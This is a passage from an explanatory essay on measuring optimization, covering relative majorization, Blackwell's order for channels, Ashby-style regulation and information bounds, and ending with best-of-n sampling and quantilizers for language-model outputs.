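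Equivalently, one result ranks at least as high as another exactly when some random process that leaves the prior unchanged turns the first into the second. For example, if the first driver forgets the traffic report half the time and falls back on habit, the new distribution is the average of the original result and the habits, and it ranks lower than the original result. This definition helps detect steering. If wind and current move a fleet of boats from jetty to jetty in a way that leaves the baseline unchanged, they can only move the fleet's distribution down the order, so if it rises, something else has acted on the boats.

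### Fewer problems with the list of outcomes

A baseline also makes the comparison depend less on how we list the outcomes. A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that a system can be made to look like a very strong optimizer by adding many physically impossible outcomes to the list and ranking them below the possible ones. These additions don't affect relative majorization, because the baseline and the system both give them zero probability. Splitting an outcome in two also has no effect, as long as the baseline and the system divide its probability in the same proportion.

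The winning chess program that finishes in any of a thousand positions can now rank above the broken one that always resigns before its first move. Suppose a baseline player resigns that early once in fifty games and reaches one of the thousand winning positions once in a million games. The winning program's curve then reaches its full height at a width of one millionth, while the broken program's curve reaches it only at 1/50. Gottwald and Braun exclude outcomes that the baseline never produces. If the baseline player never resigned so early, the obvious way to extend the curve to such outcomes would put the broken program at the top, because its curve would reach full height at a width of zero.

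An uneven baseline can also make two coins incomparable, whereas ordinary majorization can rank any two coins. If the baseline coin lands heads three times in four, a coin that always lands heads and a fair coin can't be ranked. For a target of width 1/4, the fair coin has a 1/2 chance of success when the target is tails, while the always-heads coin has at most a 1/3 chance. For a target of width 3/4, the always-heads coin is certain to succeed when the target is heads, while the fair coin has at most a 5/6 chance.

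For two outcomes and an even baseline, Shannon entropy alone reproduces the ranking. Hack and colleagues show that with an uneven baseline and any number of outcomes, no finite family of entropy-like functions can reproduce the ranking and so serve as a second law for relative majorization, which physicists call thermo-majorization.

### Divergences from the prior

The functions that agree with relative majorization include the *f-divergences*, which measure how far a result p is from a prior q. To define one, we choose a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and compute

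D_f = Σ q(x) f(p(x)/q(x)).

If the result equals the prior, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero. One result ranks at least as high as another relative to the prior exactly when *every* f-divergence with a continuous f is at least as large for the first as for the second.

Each ticket has the same ratio of new to old probability as its route, so splitting the routes into tickets leaves every f-divergence unchanged. Because the prior over tickets is even, each f-divergence becomes a sum of one convex function applied to each ticket's probability. Agreement of all such sums is equivalent to ordinary majorization, so agreement of all f-divergences is equivalent to majorization relative to the prior.

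Since the two drivers are incomparable, some f-divergences must favour each of them.

| f(t) | First driver | Second driver |
|---|---|---|
| t log₂ t | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| −log₂ t | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| (t − 1)² | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| t⁴ − 1 | 1.70 | 2.19 |

The function in the first row gives the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or relative entropy, of the result from the prior. The second row gives the divergence of the prior from the result, which is the disturbance in Garrabrant's measure. The fourth power favours the second driver because it gives the most weight to the largest ratio, the doubling of the bridge's probability.

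Like Shannon entropy for an even prior, the Kullback–Leibler divergence adds up across the stages of a decision. Suppose the first driver decides whether to avoid the tunnel and then, if so, chooses between the bridge and the ring road. The first stage raises the chance of avoiding the tunnel from 2/3 to 11/12, a divergence of 0.254 bits. The second stage raises the ring road's share of the remaining probability from 3/4 to 9/11, a divergence of 0.019 bits. Since the driver reaches the second stage 11 times in 12, the expected total is 0.272 bits, the same as the divergence for deciding in one step.

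With the other functions, the values for the two stages don't add up to the value for the single step. With (t − 1)², the two stages total 0.304, which is less than the 0.313 for the single step. With −log₂ t, they total 0.379, which is more than the single step's 0.374. Gottwald and Braun prove that any continuous cost function relative to a prior that always adds up is a constant multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

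### What the uniqueness result justifies

As with Shannon entropy, the result is a reason to choose the Kullback–Leibler divergence only if costs should add up. The result also depends on how we average the later stages. Gottwald and Braun weight each later stage by the probability that the decider reaches it *after* the earlier choice, which is sensible for a cost because a stage that is never reached adds none. If we weighted the stages by the prior's probabilities instead, −log₂ t would add up and the Kullback–Leibler divergence would not. Someone who wants to measure disturbance rather than cost might have no reason to prefer either set of weights.

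The actual amount of work also depends on the search method. A program that looks for one name in an unsorted list of 1,024 may have to check over a thousand entries. If the list is in alphabetical order, the program can halve it repeatedly and needs only about ten comparisons. Both searches start with 1,024 equally likely names and end with one, so the divergence is 10 bits for both. This matches the number of comparisons in the second search but doesn't reflect the extra work in the first.

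Additivity also doesn't show that the first driver has steered more than the second. Hack, who worked with Gottwald and Braun at Ulm University, takes a similar view of Shannon entropy. In *Order-theoretic models for decision-making*, Hack (2023) calls continuity and additivity desirable but sees no justification for them in the idea of uncertainty itself. Hack argues that entropy represents the uncertainty order no better than the many other functions that increase along that order. This is compatible with the uniqueness theorem, because the theorem assumes additivity and doesn't prove that every measure of uncertainty must have it.

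For one important family of deciders, every cost function gives the same ranking. These deciders maximize expected utility minus the Kullback–Leibler cost divided by β, so a higher β puts less weight on the cost. They do best by multiplying each option's prior probability by e^(β × utility) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. This is the gradual optimizer that Cross and colleagues used as an example. Gottwald and Braun prove that raising β always moves the resulting distribution up the majorization order relative to the prior, so a decider with a higher β has reduced more uncertainty under every cost function.

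For example, the bridge might have a utility of 1, the ring road 2 and the tunnel 0. If β makes each unit of utility double an option's weight, the habits (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) become (1/8, 3/4, 1/8). If β makes each unit quadruple the weight, they become (2/27, 8/9, 1/27). In both cases, the ratio of new probability to habit is highest for the ring road and lowest for the tunnel, but the second curve is higher at every width between 0 and 1.

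This guarantee holds only when the deciders share a prior and a utility function. The second driver's result also has the required form, with utilities of 1 for the bridge, 0 for the ring road and −1 for the tunnel. Any result that leaves every option possible is the best trade-off for some utility function, because we can set each option's utility to the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. So a result that fits the formula is no evidence that the system has a goal. To get such evidence, we would need to fix the utilities in advance, or find that the same utilities explain the system's behaviour in new situations.

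### An experiment on reaching movements

The nearest experimental work, from the same group, is *Thermodynamic fluctuation theorems govern human sensorimotor learning* (Hack, Lindig-Leon and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether two theorems from physics also describe people who adapt their movements. Ten people, three of whom co-wrote the paper, moved a hidden handle to steer a cursor to a target on a screen. After 100 normal trials, they did 20 cycles of 66 trials in which the computer often rotated the cursor's path. In each cycle, the rotation went through a fixed sequence of 25 trials, up to 20 degrees in each direction, and then, after a pause without rotation, through the same sequence in reverse.

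The theorems concern the error that changes in the environment impose on a learner. When the rotation changes, the learner's last movement would have a different error under the new rotation than it had under the old one. Adding up these differences over a sequence gives a total, W, which corresponds to work in physics. The theory assumes that, with enough practice at one rotation, a learner's movements settle into an equilibrium distribution in which a movement's probability is proportional to e^(−β × error). If a sequence starts and ends with the same rotation, Jarzynski's equality predicts that the average of e^(−βW) is 1. Crooks' theorem makes the stronger prediction that

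βW = ln(probability density of W in the forward sequence / probability density of −W in the reverse sequence).

For eight of the ten participants, the confidence interval for Jarzynski's average included 1. Three participants had adapted to less than half of the rotation on average, and Hack and colleagues kept them in for contrast. Of the other seven, six had intervals that included 1, and one had an interval from 0.01 to 0.50. The results for Crooks' theorem followed the predicted trend and were within or close to the confidence bounds over broad ranges for several participants.

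As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with an absurd error function that penalizes hitting the target. Only two intervals then included 1, both for participants who had adapted poorly. When they shuffled the order of the movements, an average of 2.33 intervals included 1. The predictions therefore don't hold for just any data. But the test is weak for some individuals because their intervals are very wide. One of the well-adapted participants had an interval from 0.03 to 138, while a simulated ideal learner with the same number of cycles had one from 0.48 to 1.64.

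These experiments do not test relative majorization. The researchers chose an error function, fitted β and calculated averages of a single number, but never compared the cumulative curves of two distributions. Hack acknowledges in the thesis that this part of the work replaces the order with the maximum entropy principle, which picks the distribution with the highest Shannon entropy that satisfies a given constraint.

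There is an indirect connection. Jarzynski's equality assumes that a learner who has reached the equilibrium distribution for a rotation stays there while the rotation stays the same. If so, each trial is a random process that leaves this equilibrium unchanged and can only move the learner's distribution down relative to it. The learner ends up at the baseline, whereas Gottwald and Braun's decider starts there and moves up. A direct test would compare the curves for the hand angles before and after each trial. The 20 cycles provide only 20 movements per participant for each point in the sequence, which gives a rough curve at best.

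### Which baseline?

Changing the baseline can reverse a ranking. An observer who knows nothing about the drivers' habits might give the three routes equal probabilities. Another, who knows that the tunnel is partly closed today, might expect that even without a traffic report, drivers would take the bridge with probability 0.15, the ring road with 0.75 and the tunnel with 0.10. The drivers' own results are still (1/6, 3/4, 1/12) and (1/3, 1/2, 1/6).

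| Baseline | Ranking | First driver's divergence, bits | Second driver's divergence, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | First driver higher | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 | Incomparable | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 0.15, 0.75, 0.10 | Second driver higher | 0.003 | 0.21 |

The first driver's distribution of outcomes is almost the same as the last baseline. Changing to that baseline reverses the drivers' order under relative majorization, and so reverses their ranking under every f-divergence that doesn't tie them.

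An analyst can't avoid choosing a baseline by requiring every possible baseline to give the same ranking, because then no two different distributions would ever be ranked. A distribution ranks at the bottom when it equals the baseline, so using the first system's distribution as the baseline ranks the second system higher, and using the second system's distribution reverses the ranking. First-order dominance can hold whatever the baseline is because it uses a preference ordering. Without one, an analyst has to defend a particular baseline, or at least a limited range of them.

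Some critics doubt that a baseline can be a fact about the system. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker objected that a measure based on a prior makes optimization depend on the observer's ignorance, because someone who writes an optimization algorithm and knows where it will end up would have to conclude that it isn't optimizing. Altair replied that Yudkowsky's bits are based on the belief that no optimizer is present, but nobody has to hold that belief, so learning how the algorithm works doesn't lower its score.

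Baker objected that this was like defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world. Altair answered that the bits measure optimization but don't define it, just as length measures an object without defining what an object is. Altair defines optimization as movement up an ordering. That definition doesn't apply to relative majorization, which has no ordering of outcomes and uses the baseline to define what counts as up.

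Another reply in the thread works for both. Suppose a room would be tidy with probability 1/2,048 without a cleaning robot, and the robot always tidies it. The robot scores 11 bits, however well we understand its program. If we become more confident that the room would otherwise stay untidy, the score goes up. The uncertainty is about what would happen without the robot, and we can investigate that with a controlled experiment. We set up the messy room and record what happens with the robot, then set it up again and record what happens without it.

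That lets us measure the baseline, but we still have to decide what counts as the same set-up. If we could reproduce the room down to the last atom, it might stay untidy every time, and the robot's score would be infinite. To get 1/2,048, we have to let something vary between runs, such as the weather or who visits. We also need many thousands of runs to estimate such a small probability well. A commenter who shared Baker's doubts argued that finding the right baseline is almost the entire problem. Someone who knows how much less likely a taco is to turn up in the desert than in Berkeley already knows most of what makes tacos harder to get in the desert.

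Demski (2023), in *Meaning & Agency*, raises a different difficulty, using Yudkowsky's example of a friend who drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The baseline might be that the friend turns at random at each intersection. With ten intersections, three choices at each and only one route that works, the arrival is worth almost 16 bits. But the visitor doesn't believe the friend turns at random. If the visitor is 99% sure of arriving, the arrival is worth about 0.01 bits under those beliefs.

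To get the 16 bits, we have to forget that the friend is an agent while keeping everything else we know about the city. That is often easy, but Demski sees no general procedure for it. Any algorithm that did it would first have to find the agent to determine what information to remove. Demski therefore regards the measure as a way to check a suspected agent, not to find one.

The controlled experiment doesn't remove this difficulty, because somebody has to decide which object to take out of the room. Relative majorization has the same limitation. If we set the baseline by replacing the driver with a device that picks turns at random, we can compare two drivers without knowing where either wants to go. But if we replace only the car's radio, the baseline already includes nearly all the steering, and both drivers will rank close to the bottom.

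## A mouse that follows the cheese: Blackwell's order

A distribution of outcomes shows where a system ends up but not what it was responding to. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses an example where this matters. A mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse sees the cheese and then moves left or right. We can compare a mouse that always follows the cheese with one that always moves away from it, one that always goes left and one that flips a coin.

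Before majorization can rank these four policies, we have to decide what counts as the outcome.

| Policy | Ends on the left, on the right | Gets the cheese, misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 |
| Avoid | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1 |
| Always left | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Coin flip | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

If the outcome is the mouse's final position, "always left" majorizes the other three policies, which tie. If the outcome is whether the mouse gets the cheese, "follow" and "avoid" tie at the top, and "always left" ties with the coin flip below them. If the outcome is the positions of both the mouse and the cheese, "follow", "avoid" and "always left" each spread their probability evenly over two of the four combinations, so they tie above the coin flip.

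An analyst who knows that the mouse wants cheese will choose the last column, but majorization was supposed to work without that knowledge.

### Policies as channels

The distribution of the mouse's final position doesn't show how the mouse responds to the cheese, because it averages over the two places where the cheese might be. A *channel* is a table that gives the probability of each output for each input, so it keeps the two cases separate. Here the inputs are the positions of the cheese and the outputs are the mouse's movements.

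| Chance of moving left, right | Follow | Avoid | Always left | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese on the left | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Cheese on the right | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |

One channel is a *garbling* of another if we can produce it by adding noise to the other's output without looking at the input again. For channels written as matrices, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) defines P as a garbling of Q if P = QM for some matrix M whose entries are nonnegative and whose rows each add up to 1. Each row of M gives the probabilities of the new outputs for one old output. *Blackwell's order*, named after the statistician David Blackwell, ranks one channel at least as high as another if the second is a garbling of the first.

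Every policy is a garbling of "follow", because somebody who sees that mouse move knows where the cheese is and can imitate any other mouse. Swapping left and right in the mouse's movements turns "follow" into "avoid" and vice versa, so the two tie at the top. "Always left" and the coin flip tie at the bottom. Neither depends on the cheese, so we can produce either one from any channel by ignoring its output.

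Blackwell's order therefore shows that a mouse responds to the cheese but not whether it wants the cheese. (MacDermott and colleagues' goal-directedness score also gives "follow" and "avoid" the same value, unless one adds a sign.) Blackwell's ranking also doesn't depend on how often the cheese is on each side. If the cheese were on the left nine times in ten, the final positions of "follow" would become more concentrated, but the mouse would respond to each cheese position as before, so its channel would stay the same.

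### Blackwell's theorem

Suppose an observer can see the mouse but not the cheese, and has to choose an action whose payoff depends on where the cheese is. A decision problem consists of the available actions and the payoff of each action in each state of the world. Blackwell's theorem states that one channel is a garbling of another exactly when the other is at least as useful in *every* decision problem, for an observer who makes the best use of each channel. Blackwell published the result in the early 1950s. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (Bertschinger and Rauh, 2013) credits Sherman and Stein with the result for finite tables like these.

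*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) explains the easy direction. An observer with the better channel can add the noise and then act as if the result had come from the worse channel. This gives the same expected payoff as the worse channel, so the best use of the better channel gives at least as much.

For the other direction, Liang gives a geometric proof based on one by de Oliveira. Suppose channel B is not a garbling of channel A. The tables that garbling A can produce form a convex set, because tossing a coin to choose between two garblings is itself a garbling, and the set contains its own boundary. B's table lies outside the set, so a flat surface separates the two. This surface assigns a weight to each cell of the table so that B's weighted total is higher than that of every table in the set.

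If each column of B's table stands for an action, the weight in a cell can be read as the payoff of that action in that state. When all states are equally likely, an observer who sees B's output and takes the matching action earns more than anyone could using A. So B is more useful than A in at least one decision problem.

This proof assumes equally likely states, but the result does not depend on that assumption. Making a state twice as likely affects the choice of action in the same way as doubling all the payoffs in that state. Bertschinger and Rauh use this to show that if one channel is at least as useful as another in every decision problem under one set of probabilities, the same holds under every set, provided that every state is possible.

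### Two mice that make mistakes

MacDermott and colleagues also consider a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. We can call it the even mouse because it is equally accurate on both sides. A lopsided mouse always goes towards the cheese when it is on the right but guesses when it is on the left.

| Chance of moving left, right | Even mouse | Lopsided mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese on the left | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
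| Cheese on the right | 0.2, 0.8 | 0, 1 |

Both mice are garblings of "follow". We get the even mouse by reversing the perfect follower's movement one time in five. But neither mouse is a garbling of the other.

To imitate the lopsided mouse by watching the even one, we must never report "left" when the cheese is on the right. The even mouse sometimes moves left and sometimes right in that case, so we would have to report "right" after either movement and could never report "left" at all. To imitate the even mouse by watching the lopsided one, we would have to change "right" into "left" 20% of the time, because the even mouse makes that error when the cheese is on the right and the lopsided mouse never does. When the cheese is on the left, we would then report "left" at most 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% of the time, but the even mouse moves left 80% of the time.

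By Blackwell's theorem, each mouse must be more useful than the other for some decision. An observer who earns one point for naming the correct side averages 0.8 points with the even mouse and 0.75 with the lopsided one. Another observer can set a trap on the left or do nothing, and setting the trap earns one point if the cheese is there and loses ten if it isn't. The lopsided mouse moves left a quarter of the time, and the cheese is then certainly on the left, so an observer who sets the trap only then averages 0.25 points. The even mouse is never reliable enough to justify setting the trap, so an observer who relies on it does nothing and earns zero.

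We can also compare channels by the beliefs they give the observer. One channel ranks at least as high as another exactly when its beliefs are a mean-preserving spread of the other's. After watching the even mouse, the observer believes that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.8 or 0.2, equally often. After watching the lopsided mouse, this probability is 1 a quarter of the time and 1/3 otherwise. Both average 1/2, but the lopsided mouse gives the highest probability, 1, and the even mouse gives the lowest, 0.2, so neither set of beliefs is a spread of the other. Unlike a spread in temperatures, a spread in beliefs is an advantage, because an observer with more extreme beliefs can choose an action to suit those beliefs.

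Single-number measures of information can rank this pair in opposite orders. The variance of the beliefs is 0.09 for the even mouse and 0.083 for the lopsided one. The *mutual information* between the cheese's position and the movement is the average number of bits by which seeing the movement reduces the entropy of the cheese's position. It is 0.28 for the even mouse and 0.31 for the lopsided one.

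Considering only one decision problem can be just as misleading. Suppose the observer watches the even mouse twice with the cheese in the same place, and the mouse's errors are independent. The observer still names the correct side 80% of the time, because two conflicting movements cancel out. But two movements to the left now justify setting the trap, which raises the average score from 0 to 0.12 points. Liang uses a similar pair of signals to show that extra information can be worthless for one decision and useful for another.

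In 1958, Claude Shannon proposed an order that ranks more channels than Blackwell's by also allowing noise on the input. We may then relabel the sides of the corridor, so the lopsided mouse ties with its mirror image, which never errs when the cheese is on the left. Blackwell's order leaves this pair unranked. If naming the left side correctly earns two points and the right side one, the mirror image averages 1.25 points and the original 1. Shannon's order still doesn't rank the even mouse against the lopsided one. *Shannon's comparison of channels characterized by optimal decision making* (Lämmel and Shikhman, 2019) gives nearly the same example, with an even channel that is right 75% of the time.

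One could also rank more pairs by considering fewer decision problems. But Yang and Yang show that if observers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, any order that ranks strictly more pairs than Blackwell's loses the equivalence between being more useful and carrying more information.

### From the cheese to success

A thermometer responds to the temperature as faithfully as a thermostat does, but it doesn't regulate anything. To tell them apart, we need a channel whose output is the result the system is supposed to control.

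Ross Ashby described regulation this way in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). In a passage reproduced in *Regulation In Biological Systems* (2019), he argues that a regulator reduces the variety that passes from the disturbances to the result. A shopper choosing between two water-baths tests both against similar disturbances of heat and cold, then compares the temperature records. *Cybernetics Regulation in Biological Systems Selection 7* (2019) quotes Ashby as saying that the better bath is the one whose record gives no information about the disturbances. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Regulator* applies the idea to an automatic pilot, which is good if the passengers can't tell whether it is gusty outside.

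For the mice, the disturbance is the position of the cheese and the result is whether the mouse gets it.

| Policy | Success if the cheese is left, right | Does movement reveal the cheese's position? | Does success reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 1, 1 | Fully | No |
| Avoid | 0, 0 | Fully | No |
| Always left | 1, 0 | No | Fully |
| Coin flip | 1/2, 1/2 | No | No |
| Even mouse | 0.8, 0.8 | Partly | No |
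| Lopsided mouse | 0.5, 1 | Partly | Partly |

For a mouse that follows the cheese, success carries no information about where the cheese is, as Ashby's account predicts. The same is true for a mouse that chooses its direction by coin flip, but the movement channel distinguishes the two. If a mouse's movement carries information about where the cheese is but its success does not, the mouse has adjusted to the cheese. To distinguish following from avoiding, we still need to know whether getting the cheese is better than missing it.

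Ashby requires more than blocking information. A good thermostat must keep the temperature within close limits, and those limits must be in the desired place. The coin flip fails the first requirement because its success varies. The mouse that avoids the cheese meets that requirement because it reliably goes hungry, but it fails the second. A result can also stay within the right limits without any adjustment. If there were cheese at both ends of the corridor, even the mouse that always goes left would succeed every time. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* similarly compares earplugs with noise-cancelling headphones. Both reduce the noise, but they differ in the channel from the noise to the device's action, because only the headphones detect the noise and produce a matching sound wave.

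Alex Flint's test in *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) is close to Ashby's. Flint calls a system optimizing if it tends towards a small set of target configurations from a much larger set of starting points, despite disturbances along the way. The channel from the disturbance to reaching the target should therefore be nearly uninformative, and success should be frequent. Moving the cheese is such a disturbance, and "always left" fails the test because its success changes when the cheese moves. A ball in a bowl passes, and Flint accepts it as an optimizing system. Adding the movement channel doesn't exclude the ball, because it rolls back to the right if we push it to the left.

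The experimenter should decide where the cheese goes, ideally at random. If a keeper usually puts the cheese where the mouse is about to go, the mouse's movements will be correlated with the cheese's position even though the mouse ignores the cheese.

The ranking of these channels still depends on the choice of outcome variable, which also made majorization ambiguous. If we describe the mouse's step as "towards the cheese" or "away from it" instead of "left" or "right", the movement channel becomes the success channel, and "always left" appears to be the most responsive policy. Swapping output labels never changes a channel's rank in Blackwell's order, but here the new label depends on where the cheese is. We therefore have to describe the mouse's action without mentioning the cheese. This is easy in a corridor, but harder for a system whose actions we naturally describe by their purpose,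 such as "answering the question".

### Was the system there at all?

A channel can also take as input whether the system is present or absent, and give the outcome as output. The row for "absent" is the baseline distribution, and the row for "present" is the outcome distribution. When two systems share a baseline, the second system's channel is a garbling of the first's exactly when some random process leaves the baseline unchanged and turns the first system's outcome distribution into the second's. This is one of the equivalent definitions of majorization relative to a baseline, so relative majorization is Blackwell's order for two hypotheses.

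Blackwell's theorem explains why the two drivers are incomparable. Suppose a detective sees which route a driver took and has to decide whether the driver heard a traffic report or followed habit, which are equally likely beforehand. The detective is right 62.5% of the time with the first driver and 58.3% with the second. Now suppose the detective may instead bet that the driver heard a report, winning 3 if right and losing 5 if wrong. The bet is never worthwhile with the first driver, but it is with the second when the route is the bridge, which this driver takes twice as often after the report as out of habit. Each driver's route is therefore more useful to the detective in one of the two situations.

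In this form, the order can compare systems with different baselines and different kinds of outcomes. The boat's autopilot ranks above both drivers. Whatever the payoffs, a detective does at least as well judging from where the boat landed whether the autopilot was on as judging from either driver's route whether that driver heard a report. But a system can be easy to detect without steering strongly. A device that does nothing but light a lamp when switched on would rank at the top if the lamp counted as part of the outcome.

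Bertschinger and Rauh describe the comparison geometrically. Each channel with two inputs corresponds to a region of the unit square, and one channel ranks at least as high as another exactly when its region contains the other's. For a system and its baseline, the upper edge of the region is the curve we used to compare the drivers.

### Combining and blurring channels

These regions also show how to combine two incomparable channels. The smallest convex region that contains both channels' regions belongs to their *least upper bound*, a channel that ranks above both and below every other channel that ranks above both. For the even and lopsided mice, the least upper bound is a mouse with three signals.

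| | Runs left | Creeps left | Goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese on the left | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Cheese on the right | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

We get the even mouse if we ignore the difference between running and creeping, and the lopsided mouse if we treat creeping left as going right. The overlap of the regions likewise gives the *greatest lower bound*, the highest-ranking channel that both mice can imitate. A mouse with this channel goes left with probability 4/7 when the cheese is on the left and 1/7 when it is on the right.

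An order is a lattice if every pair has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Bertschinger and Rauh show that Blackwell's order is a lattice when there are two inputs but not in general when there are more. With three possible positions for the cheese, two mice may have many upper bounds but no least one, so there is no single minimum level of responsiveness that a mouse needs to replace both. When there are only two positions, we can compare mice by checking just the decisions between two actions. That isn't enough for three positions, because one mouse can be at least as useful as another for every such decision and still be worse for some choice among three actions.

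*A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy* (Kolchinsky, 2019) uses the order to define the information that several sources share as the largest amount of mutual information in any channel that ranks below them all. Their union information is the smallest amount in any channel that ranks above them all. For our two mice, these are 0.15 and 0.40 bits. If information behaved like the sizes of overlapping sets, their sum would equal the sum of the two mice's individual amounts, but 0.15 + 0.40 is 0.55, while 0.28 + 0.31 is 0.59. Kolchinsky argues that we shouldn't expect the sums to match. The definitions still give an answer where the order fails to be a lattice, because they use the amount of mutual information to choose between candidates that the order leaves unranked.

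Merging *outputs* is a garbling, so it cannot raise a channel's rank, although it could raise a system's rank under majorization. Rauh and colleagues found that merging *inputs* has less predictable effects. Their example is abstract, but it also applies to mice.

Suppose the cheese is close by on the left with probability 3/8, far away on the left with probability 3/8, and on the right with probability 1/4. A sharp-nosed mouse always goes left when the cheese is close on the left, goes left one time in three when it is far away on the left, and always goes right when it is on the right. A dull-nosed mouse can't tell close from far. It goes left two times in three when the cheese is anywhere on the left, which is the sharp-nosed mouse's average over the two distances, and always goes right when the cheese is on the right.

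An observer chooses "left" or "right" and earns a point if the cheese is far away on that side, and nothing if it is close or on the other side. The observer averages 3/8 of a point with the sharp-nosed mouse and 1/2 with the dull-nosed mouse, even though the dull-nosed mouse's movements carry less information about the cheese (0.31 bits, against 0.66).

The sharp-nosed mouse's movements mostly reveal whether the cheese is close, which is no use to this observer, and they don't reliably distinguish distant cheese on the left from cheese on the right. The two mice are incomparable. So when an analyst treats several states of the world as one, the resulting channel isn't necessarily a weaker version of the original.

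### What a better nose makes possible

A mouse acts on what it smells, which may not reliably indicate where the cheese is. Its nose is a channel from the cheese's position to a smell, and its policy turns smells into movements. If the mouse has no other source of information, the channel from the cheese's position to its movement must be a garbling of its nose. A mouse whose nose is right 80% of the time, whichever side the cheese is on, therefore can't behave like the lopsided mouse, regardless of its goals or intelligence.

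This gives a bound on steering that doesn't depend on the goal. If one sensor ranks above another, a system with the higher sensor can match actions to states in every way that a system with the lower one can. It can therefore reach every outcome distribution that the other system can, in any environment where the outcome depends on the state and the action. If the sensors are incomparable, each allows better steering towards some goal in some environment.

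Blackwell's order doesn't show how much a better sensor helps. John Wentworth asked how many bits of optimization a system can gain from one bit of observation. He measured optimization by giving the system a random goal and calculating how much information the outcome carries about that goal. If we tell a blind mouse either to get the cheese or to miss it, it succeeds half the time whatever it does, so the outcome reveals nothing about its instructions. A mouse that sees the cheese can carry out either instruction, so the outcome reveals one bit, and one bit of observation has added one bit of optimization.

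Wentworth's conjecture that the gain could never exceed the number of bits observed is false. Suppose a machine prints any million-bit message, but only if the operator first sets a switch to the correct one of two positions, which changes at random. Otherwise it prints only zeros. An operator who can't see the correct position gets about half the messages through, and so averages about 500,000 bits per attempt. One bit of observation adds another 500,000. If the machine requires a 50-bit password instead of a switch, a blind operator averages about a billionth of a bit, and observing the password raises this to a million bits. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* adds that such leverage exists only where the world is already set up to provide it, as with a lock.

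Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, do have a bound of one bit per bit, but for a different quantity. They measure control by how far it reduces entropy between the initial state and the outcome. As *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* explains, their theorem states that

entropy reduction ≤ best reduction without observation + mutual information between state and action.

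In the corridor, a blind mouse can't make its success less uncertain than the position of the cheese, so the middle term is zero. "Follow" reduces entropy by 1 bit using 1 bit of information, and the even mouse reduces it by 0.28 bits using 0.28 bits. The lopsided mouse has 0.31 bits of information but reduces entropy by only 0.19 bits.

This is consistent with the password example. Without the password, the machine prints zeros almost every time, so the outcome already has almost no entropy. Observing the password lets the operator choose among outcomes without making the outcome much more certain. Touchette and Lloyd's measure doesn't include this gain because, like majorization, it doesn't depend on which outcome the system reaches.

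Observing one bit doesn't always reduce entropy by a full bit, either. In another example from the same post, a computer picks a random string of five bits and a player tries to guess it. If the guess is correct, the computer prints all zeros. Otherwise, it prints the string it picked. A player who sees none of the string can reduce the entropy of the output to 4.94 bits at best. Seeing the first bit lowers this only to 4.85 bits, while seeing all five lowers it to zero.

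Conant and Ashby proved a related result in 1970. Under their assumptions, a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, which means it has the same structure. The mouse that follows the cheese fits this description because it makes a different movement for each position of the cheese. Touchette and Lloyd's inequality applies more widely because it also covers regulators that make mistakes.

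But it can fail to detect information that a system must be using. *Goal directed optimisation requires information*, a 2026 post from a Dovetail research fellowship, describes an agent that has to go out on a day with a 50% chance of rain. It succeeds only if it takes an umbrella in the rain and leaves it at home otherwise. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time must have at least 0.92 bits of information about the weather. But the inequality doesn't show that it has any, because a blind agent that always stays at home reduces the entropy by a full bit, even though it always fails. The post therefore measures how close the results come to a goal distribution, and compares the agent with the best policy that has less information. It derives a similar inequality with a correction term, and staying at home no longer counts as successful control.

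## Picking the best of several language-model outputs

A language model gives varied answers to the same prompt, so we can often get a better answer by sampling several and keeping one. Developers usually choose by scoring the answers with a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Best-of-n* selection samples n answers and returns the one with the highest score. An alternative is to draw at random from the top 1/k of everything the model might output, such as its top tenth. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed such random draws in 2015 to limit how hard an AI system optimizes, and called a system that uses them a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer drawing from the actions a human might take behaves like a compromise between a human and a maximizer of expected utility.

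Here the model's ordinary answers define the baseline distribution, and the score defines the preference ordering. Both methods follow simple formulas, so we can work out exactly when one ranks above the other.

### The chance of reaching the top

Suppose no two answers have the same score and each individual answer is very improbable. For any fraction t, the top fraction t is then the set of highest-scoring answers that the model produces with probability t. An ordinary answer misses this set with probability 1 − t, and n independent answers all miss it with probability (1 − t)^n. Best-of-n therefore lands in the top fraction t with probability

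1 − (1 − t)^n.

Drawing from the top 1/k of answers makes each of those answers k times as likely as before. The chance that the draw lands in the top fraction t is kt when t is below 1/k, and 1 otherwise.

Raising n or k never lowers these chances, so best-of-4 dominates best-of-3, and a draw from the top third dominates a draw from the top half. The settings of each method form a *chain*, meaning that any two can be ranked. Both chains start at the baseline, with n = 1 or k = 1.

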